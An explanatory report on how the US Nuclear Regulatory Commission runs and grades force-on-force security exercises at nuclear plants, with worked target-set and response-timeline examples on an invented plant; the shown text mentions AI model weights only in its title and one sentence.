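# How the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides that a mock attack on a nuclear plant has succeeded, and what carries over to protecting AI model weights

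## What a force-on-force exercise is and how one is run

A force-on-force exercise is a live mock attack on a nuclear site. A trained team with simulated weapons tries to reach the equipment that keeps the reactor's fuel safe, and the site's guards try to stop it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, has run these exercises regularly since 1991, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, and now holds them at each operating plant every three years. The company licensed to run the plant (the licensee) must supply the defence. The attackers win if they simulate destroying a complete "target set", a minimum group of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose spent fuel.

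Most security inspections check locks, alarms, training records and plans against rules. A force-on-force exercise tests the whole security system against people who are trying to beat it. In a February 2026 background paper, NRC staff told the agency's commissioners that exercises still reveal weaknesses that are hard to find by reading a plant's security plans. Owners of other things that attackers want, such as AI developers, might use the same kind of test. A thief can steal an AI model by copying its weights, the stored numbers that are enough to run it.

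### Radiological sabotage and the standard attacker

Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so it always needs cooling. Saboteurs can therefore damage the core without reaching it, by wrecking enough of the pumps, power supplies and controls that keep it cool. Used fuel, which is stored in a pool of water, can also overheat if the water drains. The NRC calls an attack on either the core or the pool radiological sabotage. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, the mock attackers must simulate destroying enough safety equipment to start an event that would damage the core or the spent fuel pool and might release radiation.

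No private guard force can hold off every conceivable attacker, so the NRC defines a standard one that every plant must be able to defeat. This design basis threat specifies the attacker's characteristics, equipment, methods and tactics. Licensees must defend against threats "up to and including" this one, but they are not required to defend against greater ones. Section 73.55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, reveals parts of the threat. It requires licensees to place vehicle barriers far enough out to protect safety equipment from a vehicle bomb, keep watch on approaches by water, consider cyber attacks when they identify target sets, and run a programme against sabotage by insiders.

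The NRC reassesses the threat from time to time and raised it after the attacks of September 2001. Lyman (2026) writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that the changes included a larger assumed attacking force, but that the NRC never required defences against air attack by jets or drones. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists and is a long-standing critic of the agency. Two fuel factories, in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee, must also defend against a separate design basis threat, the theft or diversion of weapons-usable nuclear material.

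### The layout of a plant

An attacker on foot faces a series of nested zones at a plant. The outermost is the owner-controlled area, the licensee's land around the plant, where the licensee puts up whatever barriers its defence needs. The next is the protected area, which is behind a perimeter barrier with guarded entrances. The licensee must keep an isolation zone along the outdoor stretches of that barrier, clear enough for guards to see activity on both sides. Sensors there must detect an intruder before the intruder is fully through the barrier, and cameras must record the scene before and after each alarm.

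Vital areas hold the vital equipment and lie within the protected area, so anyone heading for that equipment has to pass at least two physical barriers. The control room, the spent fuel pool and the alarm stations count as vital areas. Unoccupied vital areas must stay locked and alarmed. The control room, the central alarm station and the post that controls final entry to the protected area must be bullet-resistant.

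Some equipment in a target set may be outside the protected area. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the licensee to document each such item and account for it in its protective strategy, which is the plan for where guards stand, how they move and what they defend.

### What the law requires

Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act, added in 2005, requires the NRC to evaluate security at least once every three years, including through force-on-force exercises. These must simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable". The NRC must also mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the result, as it finds "necessary and appropriate". Both phrases leave the agency a good deal of discretion over how hard the test is and who runs it. The NRC's own rules place a separate duty on licensees.

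The licensee's duty is in section 73.55(b). Its general performance objective is "high assurance" that work with nuclear material does not harm the common defence and security or pose an unreasonable risk to public health and safety. To meet it, a licensee must protect against the design basis threat, and its programme must prevent significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage. The licensee must be able at all times to do four things:

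- detect an intrusion;
- assess it, which means working out whether an alarm is real and what set it off;
- interdict the attackers, which means getting armed defenders between them and their objective in time to interrupt the attack;
- neutralize them, which means ending their ability to continue.

A licensee must also demonstrate all this when the NRC asks, including that its armed and unarmed staff can do their assigned jobs. In the years between NRC exercises, it must run its own drills and exercises.

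Present rules also set a minimum of ten armed responders. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would drop that number and let licensees choose a new objective, preventing any release of radioactive material that exceeds set dose limits. Existing plants could comply by continuing to prevent core damage and spent fuel sabotage, as they must now. Lyman objects that guards could then fail to stop a meltdown as bad as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 without the NRC counting it as radiological sabotage, because the projected doses to the public would fall within the limits. The objection is reasonable for any plant that adopts the new objective, since a damaged core inside an intact containment building might release very little. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), an advocacy group for advanced reactors, listed 11 January 2027 as the planned date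 for the final rule.

### One inspection from start to finish

The NRC tells the plant about the exercise in advance, because people will be running through a working nuclear site firing blanks and the licensee needs time to staff two complete guard forces. One force takes part in the exercise while the other continues to protect the real plant.

After preparing in their offices, the inspectors spend a first week on site, known as planning week. They tour the plant, study the written protective strategy and hold tabletop drills, in which they play out a series of attacks on a mock-up of the facility. The drills show how many defenders the strategy provides, where those defenders would be, and what local police and federal agencies would do. Serving members of US Special Operations Command, which oversees the American military's commando units, advise the inspectors on tactics. The team uses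 what it learns to plan attacks on the site's likely weak points.

At the end of the week, the inspectors hand their scenarios to the mock adversary force, the trained team that plays the attackers. The team writes a detailed narrative of its mission, and the inspectors approve it. The licensee then draws up the tables of events and assignments for the controllers, the referees who keep the exercise within its rules.

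The mock attackers come from the industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying body, administers one team, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra administer the other. These organisations would rather see the defenders win, so the NRC sets standards for the attackers' fitness, tactics and weapons skills, requires them to be kept separate from the plant's guards, and has its inspectors and the military advisers watch them prepare. The advisers also independently assess how well the attackers performed.

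The inspectors return two weeks later. From 2027 the gap will be three weeks, a change that outside parties had asked for. In the meantime, the attackers rehearse and the licensee works out how to simulate actions that would be unsafe to carry out for real. The licensee may also challenge parts of a scenario that it thinks are unrealistic, too vague or beyond the design basis threat.

During exercise week, the two sides fight with weapons that fire blanks and carry the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System, military training gear that registers hits by laser. The NRC supplies the gear under an agreement with the Department of Energy, which sets the standard for testing and calibrating it. NRC staff had considered letting plants use their own sets but found that these varied too much in safety and capability. Lyman compares the exercise to a sophisticated version of laser tag. Some artificiality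 is unavoidable, since controllers call time-outs and explosives are simulated. NRC staff accept that such artificialities can skew the result.

Afterwards the licensee critiques its own performance, and the inspectors evaluate that critique. They check that the licensee has recorded each deficiency in its system for correcting problems. If a weakness is serious, the licensee puts temporary measures in place while it works on a permanent fix. After watching exercises, inspectors have told plants to change how guards move and identify targets so that they do not shoot one another. The inspectors also reach a verdict on the exercise, which until 2026 was a label such as "effective" or "ineffective".

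NRC staff described this sequence in February 2026, and the NRC (2026) issued a new force-on-force procedure on 5 June. *Inspection Procedure 71130* (NRC, 2026), in effect since 1 July, lists force-on-force as one of four baseline security inspections that every reactor site must undergo. The largest change to the steps above is that a licensee may now choose to take a bigger part in writing the scenario.

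### From three exercises to one

In the 1990s the NRC held an exercise at each plant about once every eight years. According to Lyman, by 1998 it had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and the attackers had achieved their objective at 27 of the 57, even though the owners had strengthened their defences before the test. The NRC cancelled the programme that summer. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the test team, filed a formal dissent, other staff took the dispute to the press, and the NRC reinstated the exercises. Lyman says the NRC provided the team that played the attackers in those years, but the NRC says plant operators assembled it, often from their own guards, other plants' guards and state police.

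The NRC suspended the exercises again after 11 September 2001. The agency explains in *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* that guards were already at the highest level of alert and that its own security staff were busy running emergency centres and drafting new orders. It held tabletop drills at seven sites in the summer of 2002, began a pilot programme of live exercises in February 2003 and ran a transitional version in 2004. Full evaluated inspections began in November 2004, and Congress wrote the three-year cycle into law in 2005.

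Each inspection at first included three exercises led by the NRC. The agency later cut these to two, and in 2014 it added a separate inspection in which its staff observe an exercise that the licensee runs. In May 2024 the commissioners approved a further cut to one NRC-led exercise. The NRC (2025) rewrote its procedure to match, and the change took effect on 1 January 2026.

A month later the agency's own staff asked to go back to two exercises. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) argued that a single exercise may end quickly, test only one narrow line of attack and give most of the guards little to do, and that inspectors have to come back if something spoils it. Two exercises are also more likely to expose a weak guard force. If the results are independent, guards who would lose one attack in four will pass a single exercise 75 per cent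 of the time, but will win two in a row only about 56 per cent of the time. Some in the industry replied that returning to two would be a step backwards and an increase in oversight, because the NRC also observes an exercise run by the licensee.

The commissioners disagreed with their staff on this point. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memorandum of 2 April, they kept one NRC exercise per inspection, along with the observed one, until the current cycle ends in 2028. After that, they decided, the NRC should only observe a single exercise that the licensee conducts. Inspections are also set to take less inspector time. NRC staff put the nominal effort at 393 hours under the procedure then in force, and estimate 112 to 176 hours for the new design with one exercise, depending on who writes the scenario.

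### What the public can and cannot see

The public can read the law, the regulation, the definition of a target set, the staff papers on how an inspection runs and a yearly count of exercise results, but not the details needed to judge a particular exercise. The NRC withholds the specifics of the design basis threat, such as how many attackers a plant must face and what they carry, and its guide to identifying target sets. It also marks the exercise procedure it used through 2025 as non-public, and the notice announcing the replacement gives little beyond a number, a title and a date. Licensees must protect their security plans from disclosure.

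The NRC also treats the inspection schedule as sensitive, though its report for 2025 names one plant, River Bend, where an unplanned outage and a lapse in government funding pushed the inspection into 2026. Congress receives a fuller account of each year's results than the public does. When inspectors find a more serious security failing, the public learns that the finding exists but not what was wrong, because the details could help a real attacker. Anyone can look up how often the guards won in a given year, but only people with access to the protected files can tell how many attackers the guards faced, which equipment the attackers were after, or how close the attackers got to it.

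## Target sets: the groups of equipment whose loss damages the core

No licensee publishes its target sets, because an attacker could use the list as a plan. But Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US government, and the International Atomic Energy Agency have both published accounts of the general method for deriving them, called vital area identification. An outsider can therefore work out the target sets of an invented plant and see how its guards could lose most of the equipment and still keep the fuel safe.

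### The definition, part by part

The NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025), the manual chapter that inspectors use to grade exercise results, expands the short definition of a target set. The combination must be a "minimum" one, and its loss must be likely to cause "significant core damage" or uncover spent fuel, "barring extraordinary actions by plant operators".

"Minimum" means that every item in the set is necessary. If attackers destroy all the items but one, the fuel stays cool. Minimum sets can differ in size, so a plant can have one with three items and another with four. The same pump can belong to several sets.

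An item in a target set counts as lost once it cannot perform its safety function, so attackers do not need explosives. They might close a valve, cut a cable or corrupt a controller. An operator action, such as opening a valve by hand, can also be an item, and attackers defeat it by preventing the operator from carrying it out.

The NRC gives two examples of significant core damage: destruction of the core, and fuel melting that has gone past its earliest stage and affects more than a small part of the core. The test does not depend on anything outside the reactor, including how much radiation reaches the plant's neighbours.

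For spent fuel, the test is whether the pool loses its water and exposes the fuel. This involves different equipment, such as the pool's structure and its supply of make-up water, so the licensee needs a separate analysis. Fuel that has cooled for some years can move into dry casks, which need no pumps. If a site has no fuelled reactor and all its spent fuel is in casks, the NRC considers that no reactor-related target sets remain.

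Because of the last phrase of the definition, a licensee can't shorten its list by assuming that operators will improvise a rescue. It may, however, count some planned actions. The NRC's *Target set Identification and Development for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), a notice about the agency's guide for licensees, refers to "preventive operator actions that may be credited" with preventing core damage. The guide, Regulatory Guide 5.81, presumably explains how to tell these actions from extraordinary ones, but only licensees and people with clearance can read it.

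The NRC first issued the guide in November 2010, some months after the deadline for plants to comply with the current security rule. It revised the guide in December 2019, after cleared stakeholders sent 20 comments, and withheld both the comments and its replies. The NRC's public index of such guides, *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*, lists a July 2024 draft of a further revision. The guide describes approaches the NRC considers acceptable, so a licensee's own method may differ.

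### Deriving the sets for an invented plant

Engineers start from the event they want to prevent and work backwards. Here the event is significant core damage at a plant with three pumps, each of which can cool the core alone. One pump (T) runs on steam from the reactor and needs no electricity. The other two (PA and PB) are electric. Each can run on offsite power from the grid (O) or on its own emergency diesel generator (DA for PA, DB for PB). Neither diesel can supply the other pump.

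The next step is a fault tree, a diagram that breaks the unwanted event down into the failures that could cause it and joins them with "and" and "or". The core overheats only if T and PA and PB all stop. PA stops if attackers destroy the pump, or if they cut both O and DA. PB stops if they destroy the pump, or if they cut both O and DB. With a dot for "and" and a plus sign for "or", the whole tree fits on a line:

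core damage = T · (PA + O·DA) · (PB + O·DB)

Multiplying out the brackets gives every combination of losses that is sufficient. Where O appears twice in a combination it counts once, because attackers need to cut offsite power only once. What remains are the minimal cut sets, the combinations from which nothing can be removed without saving the core. There are four, and they are the plant's target sets:

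- {T, PA, PB}: the attackers destroy all three pumps.
- {T, PA, O, DB}: they destroy T and PA, and leave PB intact but without electricity.
- {T, PB, O, DA}: they destroy T and PB, and leave PA intact but without electricity.
- {T, O, DA, DB}: they destroy T and every source of electricity, and ignore both electric pumps.

Attackers who destroyed T, PA, DA and DB, four of the plant's six items, would not complete any of these sets, because PB could still run on offsite power. They would fail even if they destroyed everything except T.

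A licensee can start from the fault trees that nuclear plants already use to estimate the risk of accidents. If four independent items each have a one in a thousand chance of failing on a given day, the chance that all four fail that day is one in a trillion, and an accident analyst can reasonably ignore the combination. But a saboteur can cause all four failures on purpose, so the licensee has to add back the combinations that accident analysts discard as too unlikely.

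### What the guards have to hold

Defenders can use the same logic to work out which equipment to protect. The core is safe if T works, or if either PA or PB works and has at least one source of power. The smallest groups of equipment that keep the core safe are therefore {T}, {PA, O}, {PA, DA}, {PB, O} and {PB, DB}. Each of these groups shares at least one item with every target set, so the attackers cannot complete any target set as long as the guards hold one whole group. Protecting only PA and PB is not enough, because the attackers could destroy T and cut all power to the pumps.

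This is why a fairly small guard force can protect a large plant without keeping attackers away from everything in it. But its strategy has to work whichever target set the attackers choose, and the guards may not know which one that is until late in the attack.

Licensees must provide defence in depth, and massing the guards around T, the cheapest plan on paper, provides very little because it depends on one pump. The logic assumes that equipment works unless someone attacks it. If T failed to start on the day of an attack, the guards would have given up everything else to defend a pump that did not work. A licensee can gain some margin by defending two groups that share no equipment, such as {T} and {PA, DA}.

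### Rooms, attackers and operators

Attackers move between locations, so the next step is to map each item to its location. Suppose every item in the invented plant has its own location except the two diesels, which share room D. Anyone who gets into D can destroy both, so the set {T, O, DA, DB} requires visits to only T, the grid connection (O) and D. The two sets that mix a pump with a diesel require visits to those same three places plus a pump room. The pump room visit is unnecessary, so both sets can be dropped. That leaves two sets of locations, {T, PA, PB} and {T, O, D}.

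The guards are now worse off, even though the attackers have two target sets to choose from instead of four. Every set that involved the power supply used to require four locations, and now the attackers need only three, with less ground to cover between them. The defenders' groups become {T}, {PA, O}, {PB, O}, {PA, D} and {PB, D}, so losing a single room rules out two of the five. A thick wall between the diesels, with separate doors, would restore the original target sets.

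The licensee can then drop any set that the attackers in the design basis threat could not disable. If DB and its cables were in a vault that these attackers could not break into, the licensee could drop the two sets containing DB, leaving {T, PA, PB} and {T, PB, O, DA}. PB would then have a power supply that the attackers could not cut, and the guards could protect the core by holding PB alone. If the engineering judgement about the vault is wrong, the guards will be in the wrong place. Outsiders cannot check that judgement because the NRC does not publish what the attackers are assumed to carry.

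Operator actions are added last. Suppose the plant has a written procedure for connecting an engine-driven fire pump to the reactor's cooling system, and call that action H. If the licensee credits it, H is added to every target set. The first becomes {T, PA, PB, H}, and the guards can then prevent core damage by protecting H alone. To do that, they must keep an operator alive, with a safe path to the connection and enough time to make it. Adding an action takes one line in the analysis and makes the defence look stronger against every attack, but the operator might have to cross the site during a gun battle. If a licensee credits such actions too freely, its target sets will look harder to complete than they are. The time attackers need to destroy each item is calculated separately.

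### What the regulation requires

Section 73.55(f) of the Code of Federal Regulations gives the licensee four duties. One is to document and maintain the process it uses to identify target sets, including the site-specific analyses and the methods for grouping equipment. A list of target sets alone does not satisfy this duty. With the documented method, an inspector can trace a target set back to the fault tree and ask why a particular valve or cable is missing.

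The licensee must also consider cyber attacks. In the invented plant, if someone disabled T's controls through a computer, the attackers on foot would have to disable only two items, such as {PA, PB}. A licensee that analyzed only explosives and hand tools would miss this, because it would assume that someone has to go to T.

The duty to account for items outside the protected area would probably apply to O, since a plant's grid connection is often outside the inner fence. The licensee can account for an item without guarding it. It might decide to give up O and defend {PA, DA} instead, which keeps the fight inside the protected area. But it has to have made that decision, and it can then no longer count on {PA, O} or {PB, O}.

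Finally, the licensee must have a process for overseeing target set equipment, so that the people who write the protective strategy learn of changes to the plant, and must update the documented sets where appropriate. Engineers may reroute a cable or move a battery for good safety reasons without knowing that the new position lets one explosive charge reach two items in a target set.

### How the NRC checks the list

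Until July 2026, the NRC examined target sets in a separate inspection at each plant once every three years. The NRC's *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) justifies this inspection on the grounds that the sets are the primary basis for the protective strategy, and a strategy based on incomplete or inaccurate sets might not work against the design basis threat. Inspectors checked that the licensee had a process for identifying and updating its sets and included them in its own security reviews. They also checked whether a sample of the sets was complete and accurate and accounted for cyber attacks.

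In 2025 the NRC completed 22 target set inspections and recorded no findings. By comparison, its 26 cybersecurity inspections led to 41 findings, and its 22 reviews of protective strategies and licensees' own exercise programmes led to six. The lack of findings on target sets is only weak evidence that licensees do this work well, because the inspections were light. After rewriting the procedure in 2013, the NRC looked only at what had changed since the last visit and at a small sample of sets. NRC staff put the nominal effort at nine hours per plant every three years and the minimum at three hours. In June 2025 the agency also told inspectors in all security areas to do only the minimum sample unless a licensee performed badly. In a few hours, an inspector can find an outdated document or an obvious omission but can't rebuild a fault tree.

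That separate inspection no longer exists. In April 2026 the NRC commissioners approved replacing eight of the eleven security procedures, including the one for target sets, with two new ones. The NRC's *Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), in force since 1 July, still requires inspectors to cover target sets at each plant. They now do this as part of an annual inspection called Security Performance. The agency budgets 64 hours for that inspection, which also covers access control, equipment testing, training, staff screening and several other subjects.

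Target sets could get more or less attention under this arrangement. Splitting the 64 hours evenly among the eight subjects would give target sets eight hours a year, compared with a nominal average of three under the old arrangement. But inspectors choose samples based on what the licensee has been doing and how well it has performed, so they could easily postpone a subject with no recent findings. The staff's February proposal provided for as few as four samples a year, and the staff acknowledged that some areas might no longer be inspected at regular intervals.

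The exercises are a poor substitute for this check. In a force-on-force exercise, the attackers go after a target set that somebody has already identified, so the guards can win convincingly while a set that nobody has thought of is undefended. The NRC grades the two failures separately. Inspectors use the rules for exercise performance if the guards lose a complete target set, and the general rules for security findings if the list of target sets is wrong.

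### Missing branches and missing equipment

A list of target sets is only as complete as the fault tree behind it, and a small omission from the tree can change the result a great deal. Suppose the engineers who drew the invented plant's tree overlooked a cable room, C, that carries all the electricity for both PA and PB. Destroying C would stop both pumps even if the grid and the diesels still worked. The plant would then have a fifth target set, {T, C}, with only two items. If guards followed the original analysis, gave up T and successfully defended PA and O, attackers could still damage the core by destroying C.

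Equipment that is out of service has a similar effect. An item under repair is already lost when the attack begins, so the attackers have one fewer item to disable in every target set that includes it.

| State of the invented plant | Minimal target sets | Smallest groups that protect the core |
|---|---|---|
| DA under repair | {T, PA, PB}, {T, PB, O}, {T, O, DB} | {T}, {PA, O}, {PB, O}, {PB, DB} |
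| T out of service | {PA, PB}, {PA, O, DB}, {PB, O, DA}, {O, DA, DB} | {PA, O}, {PA, DA}, {PB, O}, {PB, DB} |
| Cable room C included in the tree | {T, C} and the original four | {T}, {C, PA, O}, {C, PA, DA}, {C, PB, O}, {C, PB, DB} |

The loss of T is the most serious outage in the table. T is the only item that could protect the core by itself, and without it attackers can succeed by destroying two pumps. This would not be rare, because T runs on the reactor's steam and cannot run once the reactor is shut down and cold. The fuel also gives off less heat by then, which leaves more time to restore cooling, so the licensee needs an analysis for that state rather than the full-power analysis with T removed.

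Licensees must ensure that changes in the configuration of target set equipment are "considered" in the protective strategy. A diesel generator under repair for two days changes the target sets, just as a permanent alteration does. The word "considered" leaves licensees some latitude in how they respond. A licensee might redraw its defences for those two days, post an extra guard, or note the outage and change nothing. The closed guide may be stricter about this, but its contents are not public.

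Attackers can also cause events that the accident studies never connected to the rest of the tree. If they break a large pipe, the core may need far more water than pump T can deliver, even though T was sufficient in every branch of the original analysis. Analysts can address this by drawing a separate tree for each way an attack could start. The analysis then grows quickly, and no test can show that it is complete.

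### Radiation dose instead of core damage

The unwanted event at the top of the tree does not suit some new reactor designs. In a molten-salt reactor, the fuel is liquid in normal operation, so "fuel melting" does not describe anything abnormal. Other designs hold so little radioactive material, or retain it so well, that fuel damage might hardly affect anyone off site. A measure that suits all of these designs has to be based on the radioactive material that escapes.

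The dose-based objective in the NRC proposal of June 2026 is such a measure. It covers a release of radioactive material from any source on the site and takes its limits from the dose values the agency already uses to judge reactor designs and sites. Those values have long been 25 rem (250 millisieverts) over any two hours to a person at the boundary of the plant's exclusion area, and 25 rem to a person at the outer edge of the surrounding low-population zone while the radioactive cloud passes.

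The NRC's target set inspection procedure once included material on "Part 100 releases", named after the part of the regulations that covers where reactors may be built and has limits of this kind. The NRC basis document records that the agency removed the material in 2013 because it no longer used such releases in grading findings.

Suppose that the invented plant's containment building, K, would keep doses below the limits even if the whole core melted. Under the change, attackers would also have to breach K, so every target set gains K and the first becomes {T, PA, PB, K}. The guards could then meet the objective by holding K alone, even if they lost every pump and the whole core melted. Lyman's objection that guards could pass while a reactor melted down describes this case.

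Existing plants could keep their present objective, and the agency expects that the alternatives would be usable mostly by new reactor designs with built-in safety and security features. The advantage of the older measure is that a licensee that has to protect the core keeps the containment in reserve. If its engineers have overlooked a cable room, the containment may still protect people nearby. A licensee that already counts the containment as part of its defence has no such reserve, so its analysis has to be right about how much radioactive material would escape and how long the barriers would last. The case for a dose limit is therefore much stronger for a reactor that physically cannot release much than for a large one that relies on a building to hold the release in.

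### Achievable target sets

Under the new objective, a licensee would look for "achievable" target sets. A set is achievable under the NRC proposal if it meets three conditions. Attackers within the design basis threat must be able to destroy or disable the items in the set. Once the attackers can no longer interfere, it must be impossible to repair the situation before doses exceed the limits. Losing the items must also lead irreversibly to doses above those limits.

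The condition about repair would make a large difference at some plants. If attackers destroyed all three pumps and the guards then retook the site, staff might have hours to bring in a portable pump. The current definition doesn't count "extraordinary" efforts to save the core. Under the proposed analysis, a licensee could remove the three pumps from its list of target sets if it showed that the portable pump would arrive in time.

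How much security a plant needed would depend on the result:

- If there are no achievable target sets, even with no credit for operators, alarms or guards, the plant would be exempt from the rest of section 73.55. Rules on matters such as cybersecurity, drug testing and protected information would still apply where relevant.
- If there are none, but only because the licensee credits such active measures, it would have to follow the applicable parts of the section. It could limit its security programme to making sure that those measures happen when needed.
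- If achievable target sets exist, the licensee would have to meet the section's requirements through its full set of security plans.

The weakness of the middle option is that a licensee may credit armed response as an active measure, and so could conclude that it has no achievable target sets because its guards would stop the attackers. Under the present definition, engineers derive the sets from equipment and operator actions alone, and the NRC then tests whether the guards can protect them. If the licensee assumes in its analysis that the guards will win, that analysis can't be independent evidence that they would. The licensee would still have to ensure that the response works, but the option would provide little assurance unless the NRC insisted on a demonstration.

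Other parts of the proposal would loosen the rules around target sets without changing the sets themselves. Licensees could omit the isolation zone along the perimeter if other equipment detects intruders equally well. They could rely partly on police or other armed responders from outside the site, or entirely with the commissioners' approval. Plants would run two tactical drills a year instead of four, still built around target sets, and each guard would take part in a full exercise every three years instead of every year. The proposal would also replace the separate section of the regulations on conflicts between safety work and security with a general duty to evaluate and manage changes, which makes the control of plant changes in 73.55(f) more important.

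The proposal would also replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" throughout the security rules. The commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean the same in practice and that the rules do not require zero risk.

The NRC estimates that the whole package, which includes changes to drug testing and work-hour rules, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry. It also argues that designers of new reactors should be able to consider security from the start, which the builders of the existing fleet did not do. Applicants under Part 53, the licensing route for advanced reactors that the NRC completed in March 2026, can already choose a security rule written for such designs. The proposal would extend that choice to new applicants under the older routes.

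Comments on the proposal were due by 27 July 2026, but ten days earlier the NRC extended the comment period (*Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026). It plans to issue a final rule in January 2027. Until that rule takes effect, the test at operating plants is still whether the mock attack would cause significant core damage or expose spent fuel.

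## Attack and response timelines

Guards have to know which equipment to defend and reach it in time. Physical protection therefore depends on two intervals, both starting at the first alarm: the time the attackers still need to finish, and the time the defenders need to assess the alarm and take up position. If the attackers need longer, the guards can fight for the target set. Otherwise, the guards arrive after its last item has failed, however well they can shoot.

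### Detection, delay and response

Detection begins when a sensor trips or a guard sees someone, but it is complete only when an operator confirms that the cause is an intruder. An alarm that the operator attributes to a deer therefore does not count as a detection.

Distance, fences, locked doors and the work of wrecking the equipment all delay the attackers. The total delay along a route, from the fence to the last piece of equipment they wreck, is the attackers' task time. Response time runs from the alarm until enough armed guards are in position to interrupt the attack. It includes assessing the alarm, alerting the guards and the guards' movement.

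Delay counts in this comparison only after the first alarm, because undetected attackers can take as long as they need to get through a barrier. Designers therefore put sensors at the outer edge of the protected area and barriers behind them. The Code of Federal Regulations allows a barrier to deter, delay or help control access, so some fences at a plant serve purposes other than delay. The NRC proposal of June 2026 would drop a minimum lighting level of 0.2 foot-candles (about 2 lux) and accept any technology that lets the plant detect and assess intruders at all times.

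### Three attacks on the invented plant

Suppose attackers cross the fence of the invented plant at 0 seconds and attack the target set {T, PA, PB} in that order. For each pump, they spend 50 seconds moving, 60 seconds breaking through a locked door and 40 seconds wrecking the pump. T fails at 150 seconds, PA at 300 and PB at 450. All the times are illustrative.

If the fence sensor works and the guards need 200 seconds, they are in position at 200 seconds. By then they have lost T, but the attackers are just reaching PA's door and have 250 seconds of work left. The core is safe as long as the guards hold either of the remaining pumps and its power supply.

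If the fence sensor misses the attackers, the first alarm may come when T's door gives way at 110 seconds. The same guards are then in position at 310 seconds, after both T and PA have failed. They can still save the core by holding PB, but the attackers need only another 140 seconds.

Slower guards, who need 350 seconds after that late alarm, are in position at 460 seconds. The attackers have already won by then, because PB failed ten seconds earlier and completed the target set.

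The deadline in all three attacks is 450 seconds, when the last item fails. To save T as well, the licensee would need guards in position within 150 seconds, which might mean posting them beside the pump permanently. Losing two pumps would be expensive for the owner, but it does not decide whether the attack succeeds. Maintenance can bring the deadline forward. If PB is already out of service, the attackers finish at 300 seconds, so guards who arrive at 310 are too late.

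Attackers can also destroy the whole set sooner by splitting up. If three teams cross the fence together and each needs 150 seconds to reach and wreck one pump, the whole set fails at 150 seconds. Guards who take 200 seconds to respond arrive too late. The public outline of the design basis threat includes several groups attacking through several entry points, so a licensee can't assume the attackers will stay together. Splitting up also makes the attackers easier to stop, because each team is smaller and the guards need to defeat only one of them to save the set. A few guards already posted near one pump may do more good than a larger force on the other side of the site.

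### The critical detection point

An analyst can find the latest useful alarm by counting back from the deadline. With a 450-second task time and a 200-second response, the alarm must come within 250 seconds of the fence crossing. The critical detection point is the last point on the path where detection still leaves the defenders enough time to respond. The three doors open at 110, 260 and 410 seconds, so the critical detection point is T's door, at 110 seconds. An alarm on PA's door, at 260 seconds, comes ten seconds too late. If the guards need 350 seconds, the alarm must come within 100 seconds, and the critical detection point is the fence.

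This calculation also shows where a stronger door would help. If PB's door took 30 seconds longer to get through, the alarm on PA's door would become useful, because the attackers would then need 220 seconds after setting it off. The same delay at PA's door would not make the alarm useful, because the attackers would spend that time before it sounds.

The simplest estimate of the guards' chances counts only the sensors up to the critical detection point. Suppose the fence sensor detects attackers 90 per cent of the time and each door sensor 80 per cent of the time. With the faster guards, both the fence and T's door count. The chance that both sensors miss the attackers is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent, so the chance of timely detection is 98 per cent. With the slower guards, only the fence counts, and the chance is 90 per cent.

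### The probability of interruption

That estimate has a hard cut-off. It treats guards who should arrive with one second to spare as certain to be on time, although real times vary. In the 1970s Sandia developed a model that allows for the variation, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI). Analysts use it to calculate the probability of interruption, P(I), which is the chance that the guards get into position on a given path before the attackers finish:

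P(I) = Σᵢ P(Dᵢ) · P(Cᵢ) · P(Rᵢ) · (1 − P(D₁)) · … · (1 − P(Dᵢ₋₁))

The sum runs over the sensors in the order the attackers meet them. P(Dᵢ) is the chance that sensor i detects them, P(Cᵢ) is the chance that the alarm reaches the guards, and P(Rᵢ) is the chance that the guards arrive in time after an alarm at that point. For every sensor after the first, the remaining factors give the chance that all earlier sensors missed the attackers.

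To find P(Rᵢ), the analyst treats both the attackers' remaining time and the guards' response time as normally distributed, meaning that they follow a bell curve:

P(Rᵢ) = Φ[(mean time left − mean response time) / √(variance of time left + variance of response time)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a margin measured in standard deviations into a probability. A margin of zero gives 50 per cent. Analysts who lack test data commonly set each standard deviation at 30 per cent of the mean. The table uses the 30 per cent figure for every task in the invented attack and for the response, and assumes that every alarm reaches the guards.

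| First alarm | Chance that the first alarm comes here | Mean seconds left | Guards in time, 200-second response | Guards in time, 350-second response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 90% | 450 | Over 99% | 81% |
| T's door | 8% | 340 | 97% | 46% |
| PA's door | 1.6% | 190 | 44% | 7% |
| PB's door | 0.3% | 40 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Weighting the last two columns by the chance of each first alarm gives a P(I) of about 0.985 for the faster guards and 0.77 for the slower ones. The hard cut-off gave 0.98 and 0.90, which was close for the faster guards but far too high for the slower ones, whose average margin after a fence alarm (100 seconds) is smaller than the standard deviation of their response time (105 seconds).

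EASI is easy to run on a spreadsheet, but its accuracy depends on three assumptions. One is that the sensors succeed or fail independently. An insider, a power fault or a break-in to the alarm computers could disable several sensors at once. If whatever defeated the fence sensor always defeated the door sensors too, P(I) for the faster guards would fall from 0.985 to 0.90.

The analyst must also know the attackers' path. Analysts usually repeat the calculation for many paths and report the lowest result, but this misses any route nobody thought of, such as a roof or a drain. Each target set has its own paths, and a single set has several if the attackers can reach its items in different orders.

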